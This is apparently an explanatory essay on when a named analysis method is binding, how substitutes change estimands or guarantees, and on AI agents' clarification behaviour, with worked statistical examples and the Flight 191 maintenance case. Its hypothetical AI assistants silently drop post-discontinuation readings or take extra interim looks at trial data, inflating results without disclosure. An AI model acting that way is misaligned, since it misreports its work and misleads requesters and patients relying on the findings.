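Disclosure lowers *L*, because the requester can correct the mistake before anyone relies on the result. Suppose *L* is $2,000. Silent substitution then has an expected loss of $100, so asking, which costs $50, is better. Now suppose the worker says at the top of his reply that he used a different method. If the named method was binding, there is a 90% chance that the requester notices and has him redo the work at a cost of $200. The average loss from a wrong substitution falls to $380 (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 2,000), and the expected loss falls to $19, so choosing a method and disclosing it is now cheaper than asking.

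If *L* is $40,000, the same note reduces the expected loss from $2,000 to $209, which is still more than a question costs. Disclosure is also worth much less when the requester can't undo the damage, for instance because the substitute test used up the only blood sample. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that agents that act too early on an unclear request can make irreversible mistakes.

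*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, an agent whose behaviour fits this calculation. Before deciding whether to ask a question, REVOIR estimates how much the answer would improve its result. By its estimate, asking was not always efficient when users could easily correct it after it had acted.

### Why the numbers are hard to estimate

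The worker can't see most of what determines *p*, since the requester has usually left out her reason for naming the method. He also tends to think about *p* when he already wants the method to be only a suggestion, such as after a model has failed to converge for the fourth time. That wish may bias how he judges the cues.

He rarely needs an exact value for *p*. Asking is worth $50 if *p* is above *c* / *L*, which is 0.125% when *L* is $40,000 and 50% when *L* is $100. A rough guess may not be enough between those extremes. When *L* is $1,000, for example, the threshold is 5%.

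A mistake about *L* is more dangerous. The loss often falls on people the worker will never meet, and it depends on what they do with the result after he has finished. If he mistakes the drug application for a notebook exercise, he underestimates *L* by a factor of 400. Finding out how the result will be used is therefore usually more useful than rereading the request for hints about *p*.

Whether an agent should ask also depends on what other work there is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that have several tasks and share one person's attention. If an agent searches for the missing information itself, that person is free to help with other tasks. If it asks, it can do independent work while it waits, which makes it more attractive to ask right away. An agent with access to the project files should therefore look for a protocol before asking, and if it still has to ask,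 it can clean the data in the meantime.

The timing of a question also affects how disruptive it is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the effect of an interruption depended on its timing and that people needed time to recover from badly timed ones. A worker can reduce the disruption by asking all his questions about methods at the start. But some problems, such as a model failing to converge, appear only during the work, so he can't avoid every later interruption.

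### Asking too often and presuming too much

AI agents assumed too much in several recent tests. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) took software and database tasks and removed or obscured some of the information that agents needed. With complete information, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had a tool for asking a person but had to decide for themselves when to use it, they solved 4–24%.

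Telling a model to ask more may not fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models relying on prompting alone either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. More reasoning didn't help either, as ordinary reasoning agents in the tests of REVOIR asked for fewer clarifications when their reasoning effort increased. REVOIR did better by choosing its questions. In a household planning task, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than an agent trained to clarify, with a fifth as many questions.

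These results probably understate the difficulty with named methods. The tests use ambiguous or incomplete requests, whereas "fit a mixed model with an unstructured covariance matrix" contains everything an agent needs to start work. It leaves out whether the analyst would accept another model, but that matters only if the first one fails, so an agent that has learned to spot gaps may not notice this one.

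Benchmarks may also fail to distinguish an agent that missed the problem from one that hid it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' replies to incomplete requests by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. These categories are close to asking about the method, choosing one and disclosing the choice, and substituting one silently. But the sorting uses only the request and the reply, so it can't distinguish an agent that knowingly changed the method and kept quiet from one that never noticed.

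*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* argues that asking too many questions is as bad as asking too few, since an agent that asks fifty per task is slower than a person doing the work by hand. At $50 each, fifty questions would cost $2,500, more than the $2,000 expected loss in the drug application. A person who has approved forty trivial choices is also likely to approve the next one without reading it. These are good arguments against asking about everything, but they don't rule out a single question where *L* is large.

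When a lot is at stake and it is unclear whether a single requested method is binding, wrongly presuming that it isn't is a worse error than asking a needless question. The question causes a small, known inconvenience. The wrong presumption can do hundreds of times more harm, and the person harmed may not learn why. Ordinary feedback tends to encourage presuming, because requesters notice an annoying question at once but may never find out about a silent substitution.

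The question should also be one that the requester can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software tasks to study which missing information affects success and what makes a question answerable. Someone who only passed on a request may not know whether its method is binding, but she can probably say whether anyone outside the team will see the result or compare it with earlier figures. Her answer may lead the worker to the person who does know.

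The table applies when the worker has a practical reason to depart from the named method. If the method is easy and works, he can use it.

| Cue | Action | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "MUST" or "shall" in a specification that applies to the job | Follow | If the method won't run, stop and ask the release authority. |
| "SHOULD" in such a specification | Choose and disclose | Weigh the consequences first and give the reason for departing from it. |
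| Exact version, parameter or standard number, with no reason given | Ask | Look for a plan or an earlier result that uses it before asking. |
| "Or equal" | Choose and disclose | Identify the substitute and show that it has the listed characteristics. |
| A reason that a better substitute would not satisfy, such as a loan agreement | Follow | Ask whoever is owed the method if it can't be used. |
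| A reason of convenience | Choose and disclose | Explain how the substitute serves the same purpose. |
| A plan, protocol or contract that names the method | Follow | Use any fallback it allows and report doing so. |
| An outside reader, but no known rule | Ask | Find out what the reader requires or has been told. |
| Earlier results that the new one must match | Follow | Copy the old method, including its rounding and settings. |
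| A protocol or validation report that the request doesn't mention | Ask | Find out whether it covers this job. |
| A casual request in a strictly regulated field | Follow | Look up the required method and ignore the tone. |
| Strong wording about taste, with little at stake | Choose and disclose | Tell the requester and offer to redo the work. |
| No cue, in an unfamiliar field | Ask | Look at past examples, then describe the intended step in concrete terms. |
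| No cue, private or exploratory use, easy to redo | Choose and disclose | Mention the change in one line. |

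## Checking whether another method answers the same question

A school has one class of 10 pupils and one of 40. Its average class has 25 pupils, but its average pupil is in a class of 34, because most pupils are in the large one ((10 × 10 + 40 × 40) / 50). Both figures are correct, but a head teacher who will multiply the figure by the number of classes to order textbooks needs 25, while 34 is the right figure for a parent wondering how crowded lessons will be. If the head asked for the first figure and an assistant calculated the second, the spreadsheet would show no error, and 34 would look like a normal class size.

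Statistical substitutes can fail in the same way. The replacement runs without errors and gives a sensible number, but it estimates a different quantity from the one the requester needed. A worker considering a substitute should compare what the two methods estimate before comparing their results.

### The parts of an estimand

One widely used scheme for describing estimands comes from clinical trials. ICH set it out in its 2019 E9(R1) addendum, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued to drug companies as guidance under the title *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials* (2021). Researchers usually count five attributes, as *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) does: the treatment, the population, the variable, the handling of intercurrent events and the summary measure.

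In the blood-pressure trial, the treatment is the drug compared with the placebo. The population might be adults with high blood pressure. The variable is each patient's change in blood pressure by the eighth visit, and the summary measure is the difference between the two groups' average changes.

Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it can exist. A patient who stops taking the drug in week three still has a blood pressure at the eighth visit, but it no longer shows what the drug does to someone who takes it. A patient who has died has no blood pressure to measure. A missed appointment is different, because the patient had a blood pressure that day but nobody recorded it. ICH treats that as missing data, which is a problem for the analysis rather than part of the question.

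There is some dispute about whether the handling of these events is a separate attribute. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, count four attributes in the addendum and doubt that it was meant to have a fifth. In December 2025 an industry working group asked ICH to clarify whether an event that the treatment or population already covers still needs a separate mention. For someone comparing two methods, the number of attributes matters less than checking how each method handles patients who stop treatment.

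### When patients stop taking the drug

Suppose 60% of the patients who receive the drug keep taking it, and their blood pressure falls by 10 mmHg. The other 40% stop. Their blood pressure was down 6 mmHg when they stopped, but is down only 2 mmHg at the end of the trial. Every placebo patient's blood pressure is down 2 mmHg throughout. ICH describes five strategies for handling an event such as stopping, and they give different answers to "How well does the drug work?"

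| Strategy | Question | Answer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much does the drug lower blood pressure, whether or not patients keep taking it? | −4.8 mmHg | The trial also measured the patients who stopped. |
| Hypothetical | How much would it lower blood pressure if everyone kept taking it? | −8 mmHg | Those who stopped would have responded like those who stayed. |
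| Composite variable | How many more patients succeed, if success means finishing the treatment with a fall of at least 5 mmHg? | 60 percentage points | Stopping is a real failure from the patient's point of view. |
| While on treatment | How much does it lower blood pressure up to the point where a patient stops? | −6.4 mmHg | It makes sense to compare patients after different lengths of time. |
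| Principal stratum | How much does it lower blood pressure in the patients who would keep taking it? | −8 mmHg | The same kind of patient on placebo also changes by −2. |

The −4.8 comes from averaging everyone in the drug group (0.6 × −10 + 0.4 × −2 = −6.8) and subtracting the placebo group's −2. This calculation requires random assignment, so that the groups are comparable, and a final reading from everyone. It doesn't require a guess about how the patients who stopped would have done on the drug. The result correctly measures the effect of assigning patients to the drug. For that reason, Hernán and colleagues reject the description "biased towards the null", which people sometimes apply to such a figure because stopping brings it closer to zero.

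The −8 for the hypothetical strategy depends on a guess about how the patients who stopped the drug would have done if they had stayed on it. If they would have reached only −4, perhaps because the drug was hardly working for them, the drug group would have averaged −7.6 and the effect would be −5.6. The guess can't be checked against the trial's final readings, because nobody observed those patients on the drug at the end.

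Of the two −8s in the table, the hypothetical figure is for all patients if nobody stopped taking the drug, while the other is only for patients who would not stop anyway. They are equal only because everyone is assumed to respond alike. If the hypothetical figure is really −5.6, the figure for patients who would not stop is still −8. Hernán and colleagues describe confusing the two as a common misconception. They also question how useful the second figure is, since a doctor can't identify in advance which patients would keep taking the drug.

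Their broader objection is that no doctor would keep patients on a drug through serious side effects, so knowing the effect of doing so is of little use. They prefer to describe a realistic treatment, including the grounds for stopping it. Suppose 25% of the drug group stop because of side effects that the protocol lists as a reason to stop, and 15% because they dislike the clinic. Only the second group has departed from the protocol. If those 15% would have reached −10 had they stayed on the drug, the effect of following the protocol is (0.75 × −10 + 0.25 × −2) − (−2) = −6. A more basic objection applies to the "while on treatment" strategy, which specifies the data to use but not the quantity being estimated.

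An AI assistant could change the strategy without noticing. Suppose the plan calls for the −4.8, but while cleaning the data the assistant deletes all readings taken after patients stopped the drug, because they seem irrelevant to how the drug works. The mixed model still runs, but it now estimates the missing final readings from each patient's earlier ones and from the patients who stayed on the drug, which pulls the result from −4.8 towards −8. The drug looks better than it should, and nothing in the output shows the change. ICH warns that it is often implausible to assume that the unrecorded outcomes of patients who stopped resemble those of patients who continued.

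### Odds ratios with and without a covariate

In a trial, a covariate is something researchers record about patients before treatment, such as age or how ill they are. Dropping one can simplify a model or help it converge, but whether this is harmless depends partly on the summary measure.

In another made-up trial, half the patients have severe disease and half have mild disease. On placebo, 20% of the severe cases and 50% of the mild cases recover. On the drug, 50% and 80% do. The odds of recovering are the chance of recovery divided by the chance of not recovering, so for the severe cases they rise from 0.25 (0.2 / 0.8) to 1, an odds ratio of 4. For the mild cases they rise from 1 to 4, which is also an odds ratio of 4. But when the analyst combines the two kinds of patient, 35% recover on placebo and 65% on the drug, and the odds ratio is 3.45.

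The gap arises because odds don't average the way risks do. On the drug, the severe and mild cases have odds of 1 and 4, which average 2.5, but their combined recovery rate of 65% corresponds to odds of only 1.86. Combining the cases on placebo lowers the odds by a smaller proportion, from an average of 0.625 to 0.54, so the ratio between drug and placebo shrinks. The gap isn't due to confounding, where the groups differ in some way that distorts the comparison, because both groups are half severe and half mild. It would be the same in a trial with a million patients.

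FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) distinguishes a conditional effect, which applies within a subgroup of similar patients, from an unconditional effect, which compares treating the whole population with treating nobody. In the made-up trial, the conditional odds ratio is 4 and the unconditional one is 3.45. The guidance's own hypothetical example has an odds ratio of 8.0 in each of two subgroups and 4.8 overall. The guidance recommends that companies specify in advance which kind of effect they want. It doesn't require either kind, but a company's analysis plan can make one binding.

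The odds ratio of 4 relies on random assignment, complete data on recovery, and the drug having the same odds ratio in both kinds of patient. The 3.45 doesn't require the odds ratios to be equal, but it depends on the mix of patients. If 80% had severe disease, the overall figure would be 3.62 (26% against 56% recovering), while the ratio within each subgroup would stay at 4. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) makes the same point with another example. The conditional estimand also changes if the model does, as *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) points out. Adjusting for age instead of disease severity would therefore give a third quantity.

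The problem disappears if the analyst reports the difference in recovery rates. The drug raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points in the severe cases, the mild cases and everyone combined, so leaving out severity does not change the estimand. According to FDA, though, adjusting for covariates generally gives a narrower interval.

An analyst can also adjust for severity and still estimate the unconditional odds ratio. In a method FDA describes, the analyst fits a model that includes severity, uses it to predict every patient's chance of recovery on the drug and then on placebo, and averages each set of predictions. Here the averages are 65% and 35%, which again give an odds ratio of 3.45. So readers can't tell from a model's list of covariates alone which odds ratio the analyst is reporting.

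### Averages over different people

A substitute can also change the population without removing anyone from the dataset. Suppose a school has 100 strong pupils and 100 weak ones, and offers free exam coaching. Coaching adds 2 marks for a strong pupil and 10 for a weak one, but 80 of the strong pupils attend and only 20 of the weak ones. (These figures are made up too.)

The average effect over all 200 pupils is 6 marks. Over the 100 who attended, it is 3.6 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10), because most of them were strong pupils who gained little. Statisticians call the first figure the average treatment effect and the second the average treatment effect on the treated. A head deciding whether the coaching was worthwhile for those who came needs the second figure. If she is considering making it compulsory, she needs a third figure, the 8.4 marks that the pupils who stayed away would gain on average.

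Two common methods give the first two figures. In one form of matching, the analyst pairs each attender with a similar pupil who didn't attend, using some non-attenders more than once, and averages the differences. That gives 80 differences of 2 and 20 of 10, an average of 3.6. In one form of weighting, the analyst divides each pupil's count by the share of similar pupils who made the same choice. The 80 strong attenders count as 100 pupils (80 / 0.8) and the 20 weak ones count as 100 (20 / 0.2), so the differences of 2 and 10 get equal weight and average 6.

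A method's name doesn't settle which average it estimates. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that matching, weighting and regression can each estimate either one. An analyst who asks for "propensity-score weighting" may therefore not have specified the estimand, and a worker who reproduces her method exactly can still choose weights for the wrong average.

Both figures depend on the assumptions that every group contains some attenders and some non-attenders, that coaching means the same thing for everyone, and that one pupil's coaching doesn't affect another's marks. The figure of 6 also requires that, within each group, attenders and non-attenders would have had the same average score if neither had been coached, and the same average score if both had. The figure of 3.6 requires only the first of these two conditions, because the attenders' marks with coaching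 are already known. If the keener pupils in each group were the ones who came, both figures would include some of the effect of their keenness.

### Comparing two methods attribute by attribute

A worker can compare the two methods by writing the estimand of each in words, comparing the descriptions attribute by attribute, and then, if they match, comparing the assumptions. For the blood-pressure trial, the first description might be "the difference in average change by the eighth visit if all the trial's patients had the drug rather than the placebo, whether or not they kept taking it." If he can't write a sentence like that for the substitute, he doesn't yet know what it estimates.

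Suppose the mixed model fails, and the assistant proposes an ordinary regression instead. The regression would use each patient's last reading from while they were taking the treatment, and would include only patients who attended at least four visits.

| Attribute | Named method | Substitute | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Drug or placebo | Drug or placebo | Yes |
| Population | Everyone in the trial | Patients who would attend at least four visits | No |
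| Variable | Change by the eighth visit | Change by the last reading on treatment | No |
| Stopping treatment | The eighth-visit reading still counts | Later readings don't count | No |
| Summary measure | Difference in average change | Difference in average change | Yes |

Fitting an ordinary regression instead alters three of the five attributes, though it sounds like a small technical change. The worker can't fix this by showing that the regression fits the data well. Someone would have to agree to a different question, which in a trial that ICH covers usually means amending the protocol.

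The first description is often harder to write, because the requester has named a method but not the question behind it. ICH wants trial teams to start from the clinical question and not let the method of analysis determine the estimand. A worker who has received only the method has to infer the question from it, and a plan or an earlier report may help. Otherwise, he can ask the analyst a question that requires no statistics, such as "Should a patient's last reading count if it was taken after she stopped the drug?"

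If all five attributes match, he compares the methods' assumptions. In the original substitution of compound symmetry for the unstructured model, for example, both models estimate the same difference at the last visit in the same patients. But compound symmetry also assumes that every pair of visits is equally correlated, although readings a week apart are probably more alike than readings two months apart. If that assumption is wrong, the interval may be too narrow. The estimate may also be off, because the model uses those correlations to account for missed visits.

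To check assumptions, ICH recommends a sensitivity analysis, which keeps the estimand fixed and varies the assumptions in a structured way. If the analyst changes several things at once, it can be hard to tell which one changed the result. If she also changes the estimand, the result may differ only because she asked a different question.

### Why similar results are weak evidence

Running both methods on the data to see whether they agree can mislead, because methods that answer different questions can still give the same result on one dataset. In the coaching example, only 20 strong pupils stayed away. If the analyst matches without using any non-attender twice, she can form 20 strong pairs and 20 weak ones, and the average difference is 6. That equals the average for all pupils, so she might conclude that this form of matching estimates it. At another school, where 80% of the strong pupils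 and 50% of the weak ones attend, she would get 20 strong pairs and 50 weak ones. Matching would give 7.7, while the average for all pupils would still be 6.

Different estimands have the same value when whatever distinguishes them is absent. The hypothetical and treatment policy figures are equal if nobody stops taking the drug. The average effect of coaching is the same for attenders as for all pupils if coaching helps every pupil equally. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) shows that the conditional and unconditional odds ratios are equal if the covariate has no bearing on the outcome. Two methods may therefore agree on one dataset because of a feature of that dataset, and disagree on the next.

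Small samples make the test even weaker. If each estimate has a margin of error of 4 mmHg, results of −4.8 and −8 mmHg look compatible even though the methods estimate different quantities. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because two sound methods with the same estimand can give somewhat different results by chance.

A better test uses data on which the methods should disagree. The worker can simulate a trial in which 40% of patients stop treatment and the true answers are −4.8 and −8, run both methods on it many times, and see which answer each approaches. This takes perhaps an hour, or minutes for an AI agent. If both approach −4.8, that is reasonable evidence that they share an estimand in trials like the simulated one, though one may still have a worse error rate.

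Agreement between two analysts can also mislead if both make the same mistake. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a task that involved comparing cases on either side of a cutoff. All nine produced code that ran, but models from two different companies returned the same estimate, 5.075 instead of the reference value of 1.428, because both had used only a truncated range of the data.

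### How well language models identify the estimand

Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions about real datasets, most from political science papers and the rest from textbooks. For each question, the model had to specify the estimand, the research design and the variables, and then calculate an estimate. It named the estimand correctly in 74.7% of cases and got the whole specification right in 37.9%. Yet 83.3% of its estimates fell within the 95% interval around the reference estimate. At least 79 of the 174 answers therefore had an estimate inside that interval but a mistake in the specification, often a missing control variable.

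The 74.7% score may understate how often the model identified the right effect. Of its 44 wrong labels, 28 came from studies that compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost Japanese elections. The correct label in the benchmark for the effect at the cutoff is a "conditional" average effect, but the model's label was "local". In the benchmark, "local" refers only to the effect among people for whom an outside push, such as a letter encouraging them to vote, changed their behaviour. Economists often use "local" for both effects, so some of these errors may be only about terminology. Counting all 28 as correct would raise the score to 90.8%.

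Other mistakes were more substantial. One study tested whether having more sisters affects men's views on gender roles. It used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, to separate the effect of sisters from other differences between families. The model did not use that sibling's sex and reported an average effect for everyone.

In the main coding test by Zhang and colleagues, language models wrote 426 analyses that ran without error on simulated data. Of these, 66 (15.5%) failed the check, 40 because their estimate was more than 50% away from the reference and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. With a tolerance of 10%, 27.2% failed. The check compares only numbers, so it can't distinguish a wrong estimand from a coding mistake.

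In a second test, models had to commit to a design before seeing any data, and some misread estimands that their instructions had stated explicitly. Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the error rate because it depended heavily on how they marked the designs. The share of designs without a serious mismatch rose from 12% to 75% as they stopped counting mismatches on points that the instructions had left open.

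Replacing the models' own designs with a reference design and its detailed conventions raised the share of runs that recovered both the estimate and its standard error from 15.0% to 51.5%. Claude agents had built the reference designs, and the two Claude models did best with them, but the other models also improved, from 9.3% to 39.4%. On the two newest tasks, only the Claude models improved. The result gives some support to writing the estimand and conventions into a request, though nearly half the runs still failed.

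Both benchmarks draw mainly on economics and political science, and neither scores how a model handles patients who stop treatment. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) comes closer to the comparison a worker needs to make. It contains 49 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair are about the same evidence but differ in a detail such as the population, outcome or estimand. It also has a separate label, "Wrong Target", for evidence that addresses a different question from the one asked.

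## Checking whether another method keeps the same guarantee

Two methods can estimate the same quantity in the same people and still have different guarantees, as the two simple models in the mouse simulation did. A guarantee describes how a method behaves in every case where it might be used, so one good result is weak evidence that a substitute has the same guarantee. The worker has to find out what produces the guarantee.

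### Testing more than once

Suppose a company plans to test a drug once, after 500 patients, at the 5% level. If the drug does nothing, the test has a 5% chance of finding an effect. An AI assistant that can see the data as they arrive instead runs the test after every 100 patients, planning to stop as soon as the result is significant. The assistant uses the test the company chose and the right outcome measure, but testing up to five times raises the chance of a false positive above 5%.

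According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969 that five equally spaced looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 14.2%, and 100 looks raise it to 37.4%. Five independent tests would raise it to 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵). Repeated looks raise it less because each one reuses the data from those before it.

The final printout doesn't show how often the assistant looked at the data. If the trial runs to 500 patients and gives a p-value of 0.03 (a 3% chance of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing), the software prints the same 0.03 whether the assistant looked once or five times.

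One good reason to look at results early is to spare patients the worse treatment. The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine planned five analyses and kept its error rate by using a stricter threshold at each. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% evenly, giving 1% for each of five looks. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explains that this works because the chance of at least one of several errors happening can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

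Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here because each look includes the data from earlier ones. Among the alternatives in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, Pocock's rule uses a significance threshold of 1.58% at each of five looks, while the O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts very strict and rises to 4.17% at the last look. A p-value of 0.03 at the fifth look is significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. Both rules keep the 5% guarantee, but choosing between them after seeing the 0.03 breaks it.

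McPherson later explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note. He showed that ten looks raise the error rate to nearly 20% and that a threshold of 1.07% brings it back to 5%, and he said the protocol should fix the number and timing of the looks (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Newer methods, called alpha-spending functions, let a team change the timing during the trial, but the decision to look must not depend on the data so far. An assistant that takes an extra look because the drug seems to be doing better can lose the guarantee even if it applies the formula correctly.

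### One false finding or a small share of them

Testing many things at once causes a similar problem. *Performing multiple test in a single experiment* points out that if researchers compare 100 useless drugs with a placebo at the 5% level, they should expect about five to look effective. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 99.4%.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both account for testing many hypotheses, but they give different guarantees. Bonferroni limits the chance of making any false finding, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among all reported findings.

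Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024 and five values above 0.2. Bonferroni compares each with 0.005 (0.05 / 10) and accepts two findings. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest value with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. It accepts the largest value that meets its threshold and every smaller one. The fifth value, 0.024, is below its threshold of 0.025, so Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five findings.

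If Benjamini–Hochberg at a 5% rate gives 40 findings, about two of them may be false. The guarantee is an average over many studies, so a particular list of 40 might contain no false findings or six. A biologist who plans to retest 40 genes can accept two false findings, but a hospital regulator who plans to publish the names of 40 surgeons with unusually high death rates probably can't. If the regulator asked for Bonferroni and the analyst used Benjamini–Hochberg, she would get a longer list of names and might think the analysis was simply more sensitive.

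Replacing Benjamini–Hochberg with Bonferroni does less harm than the reverse. Bonferroni keeps the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, because a method that rarely makes any false findings also has a low expected share of them. The Bonferroni guarantee also holds however the tests are related, whereas the usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires them to be independent or related in certain ways. But with Bonferroni, the biologist would miss more of the genes that matter.

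### The best answer or a good one

A cashier has coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and wants to pay out 6 with as few coins as possible. A greedy rule, which repeatedly takes the largest coin that fits, gives 4 + 1 + 1, or three coins. Dynamic programming gives 3 + 3, or two coins.

Dynamic programming solves every smaller amount first. To pay 6, a last coin of 1, 3 or 4 leaves 5, 3 or 2. The method has already computed that those amounts need two coins, one coin and two coins, so it uses the 3, for a total of two coins. It guarantees the fewest coins because it checks every possible last coin, which the greedy rule doesn't do.

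A casual test can easily miss the difference. For amounts from 1 to 20, the two methods use different numbers of coins only for 6, 10, 14 and 18, so a tester who tries three different amounts from that range at random has a 49% chance of seeing no disagreement. Choosing the amounts more carefully would help, but the tester first has to suspect that the methods differ.

A substitute may have the same guarantee only under certain conditions. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, the greedy rule always uses the fewest coins, so a programmer can safely use it in a vending machine. But if the machine runs out of 5-cent coins, it will pay 30 cents as one 25 and five 1s, when three 10s would do. The programmer would have to check that the machine always has 5-cent coins.

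A guarantee that no better answer exists matters when somebody will rely on it. Suppose a haulier with 12 vans asks for the fewest that can make tomorrow's deliveries, and a quick rule finds a plan that uses 13. The plan shows that 13 vans are enough but not that 12 are too few, so it isn't a good reason to buy another van.

### Numbers that only look random

An ordinary random-number generator calculates each number from the ones before it. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on, and it produces every number from 0 to 15 once before it repeats. Anyone who knows the rule and sees an 11 can predict that the next number is 10, but counting how often each number comes up would not reveal this flaw.

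Real generators are much better, but many have the same weakness. Python's default generator passes most statistical tests of randomness, yet someone who has seen 624 consecutive full outputs can calculate all the later ones. If a website used those outputs as password-reset codes, an attacker could request codes for his own account until he had enough to predict the code for somebody else's.

A cryptographic generator is meant to assure that nobody can feasibly predict the next output without knowing its secret starting value, however many outputs they have seen. That assurance depends on keeping the starting value secret and on a mathematical problem being as hard as experts believe. Statistical tests can't establish it, because they only look for the patterns that their designers thought of. (Where a rule requires certified cryptography, even a sound generator may not be acceptable.)

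For a simulation, the ordinary random number generator may provide the right guarantee. A researcher who asks for it with seed 2071 probably wants a colleague to be able to repeat the run exactly. If an assistant switches to the operating system's cryptographic generator, the numbers become harder to predict, but the run becomes impossible to repeat.

### Noise that gives away the answer

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy, and ε = 0.5 gives a factor of about 1.65. Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. The number is 100 if Ann is one of them and 99 if she isn't. A standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. With this noise, a published figure of 100.6 could plausibly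 have come from either number.

In theory, the noise can be any real number, but computers can represent only some real numbers. As an exaggerated example, imagine a computer that can add noise only in multiples of 0.3. If the true count is 100, it might publish 100.3, 100.6 or 100.9. If the count is 99, it might publish 100.2, 100.5 or 100.8, but never 100.6. Anyone who sees 100.6 and knows the true count is 99 or 100 can tell that Ann has HIV. *Tiny bits matter*, from the privacy-software company Tumult, explains that an output may reveal who is in the data if one database can produce it and the other can't.

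Real floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for most calculations with fractions, has far smaller gaps, but Mironov (2012) showed in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* that they are still large enough to exploit. The textbook way of generating Laplace noise leaves gaps among the possible outputs, which let an attacker break the guarantee with only a few queries. All four general-purpose systems then available to the public were vulnerable. According to *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, the last bits of the noisy output can often reveal the true value.

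A programmer who checks that the noise has the right average and spread would not notice the substitution. He may not think he has substituted anything, because he followed the textbook formula and used the named distribution. But the computer replaced real numbers with floating-point ones, and the proof of privacy covers only real numbers.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) carried out a similar attack on another common kind of noise, including in deep-learning models trained with differential privacy. They also described timing attacks, which rely on how long a program takes to run rather than on its output, so hiding the last digits is not enough to make an implementation private. Desfontaines (2023) warned against improvised fixes and recommended using a library with a proven one. Of the libraries he listed, OpenDP had fixed the problem, while Diffprivlib had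 only an optional remedy for Laplace noise.

### American Airlines Flight 191

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 took off from Chicago's O'Hare airport with 271 people aboard. Just before the plane left the ground, its left engine broke away along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The plane crashed about half a minute later, killing everyone aboard and two people on the ground.

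About eight weeks earlier, mechanics had removed that engine and pylon to replace bearings where the pylon joins the wing. The plane's maker, McDonnell Douglas, recommended removing the engine first and then the pylon. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), American had decided to remove them as one piece with a forklift, which saved about 200 hours of labour per plane. The airline also had a safety reason, since mechanics had to disconnect only 27 fuel lines, hydraulic lines and electrical connections instead of 79. Its staff knew that United Airlines already moved the engine and pylon together, using an overhead hoist.

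American was entitled to make this change, but that did not make it safe. US rules let airlines write their own maintenance steps without approval from the manufacturer or the Federal Aviation Administration, so the manufacturer's sequence was not binding. A representative of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, testified that the company would not encourage the shortcut because of the risk in rejoining the combined unit to the wing, and that American's staff had been told this.

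The maker's sequence limited the force that a mistake could put on the pylon. The pylon alone weighed 1,865 lb, and its centre of gravity was about 3 feet in front of its forward attachment. With the engine on, the weight was 13,477 lb and the centre of gravity was about 9 feet in front of that attachment. The rear attachment was about 6 feet behind the forward one. If the support sank while only the forward attachment was connected, the load would tip around that point and drive the rear of the pylon up into a fitting on the wing.

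By leverage, the pylon alone could press on the fitting with about 930 lb (1,865 × 3 / 6), and the pylon and engine together with about 20,200 lb (13,477 × 9 / 6). In tests, the flange at the rear of the pylon cracked under less than 8,000 lb. Taking the engine off first kept this force far below the level that would crack the flange, though it did not rule out all damage.

The mechanics then made a second substitution, disconnecting the rear attachment before the forward ones because they found American's sequence difficult. This created the pivot. The NTSB found no evidence that they told the airline's engineers about the change. The forklift also ran out of fuel for a time, and later tests showed that its forks could sink an inch in 30 minutes without power. The flange cracked at some point during the work.

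Nobody noticed the crack. American's instructions didn't require an inspection of the pylon structure before or after the mechanics put it back. The engine was on the wing with new bearings, just as it would have been under the maker's procedure. The crack was about 10 inches long when the plane went back into service, and metal fatigue extended it to about 13.

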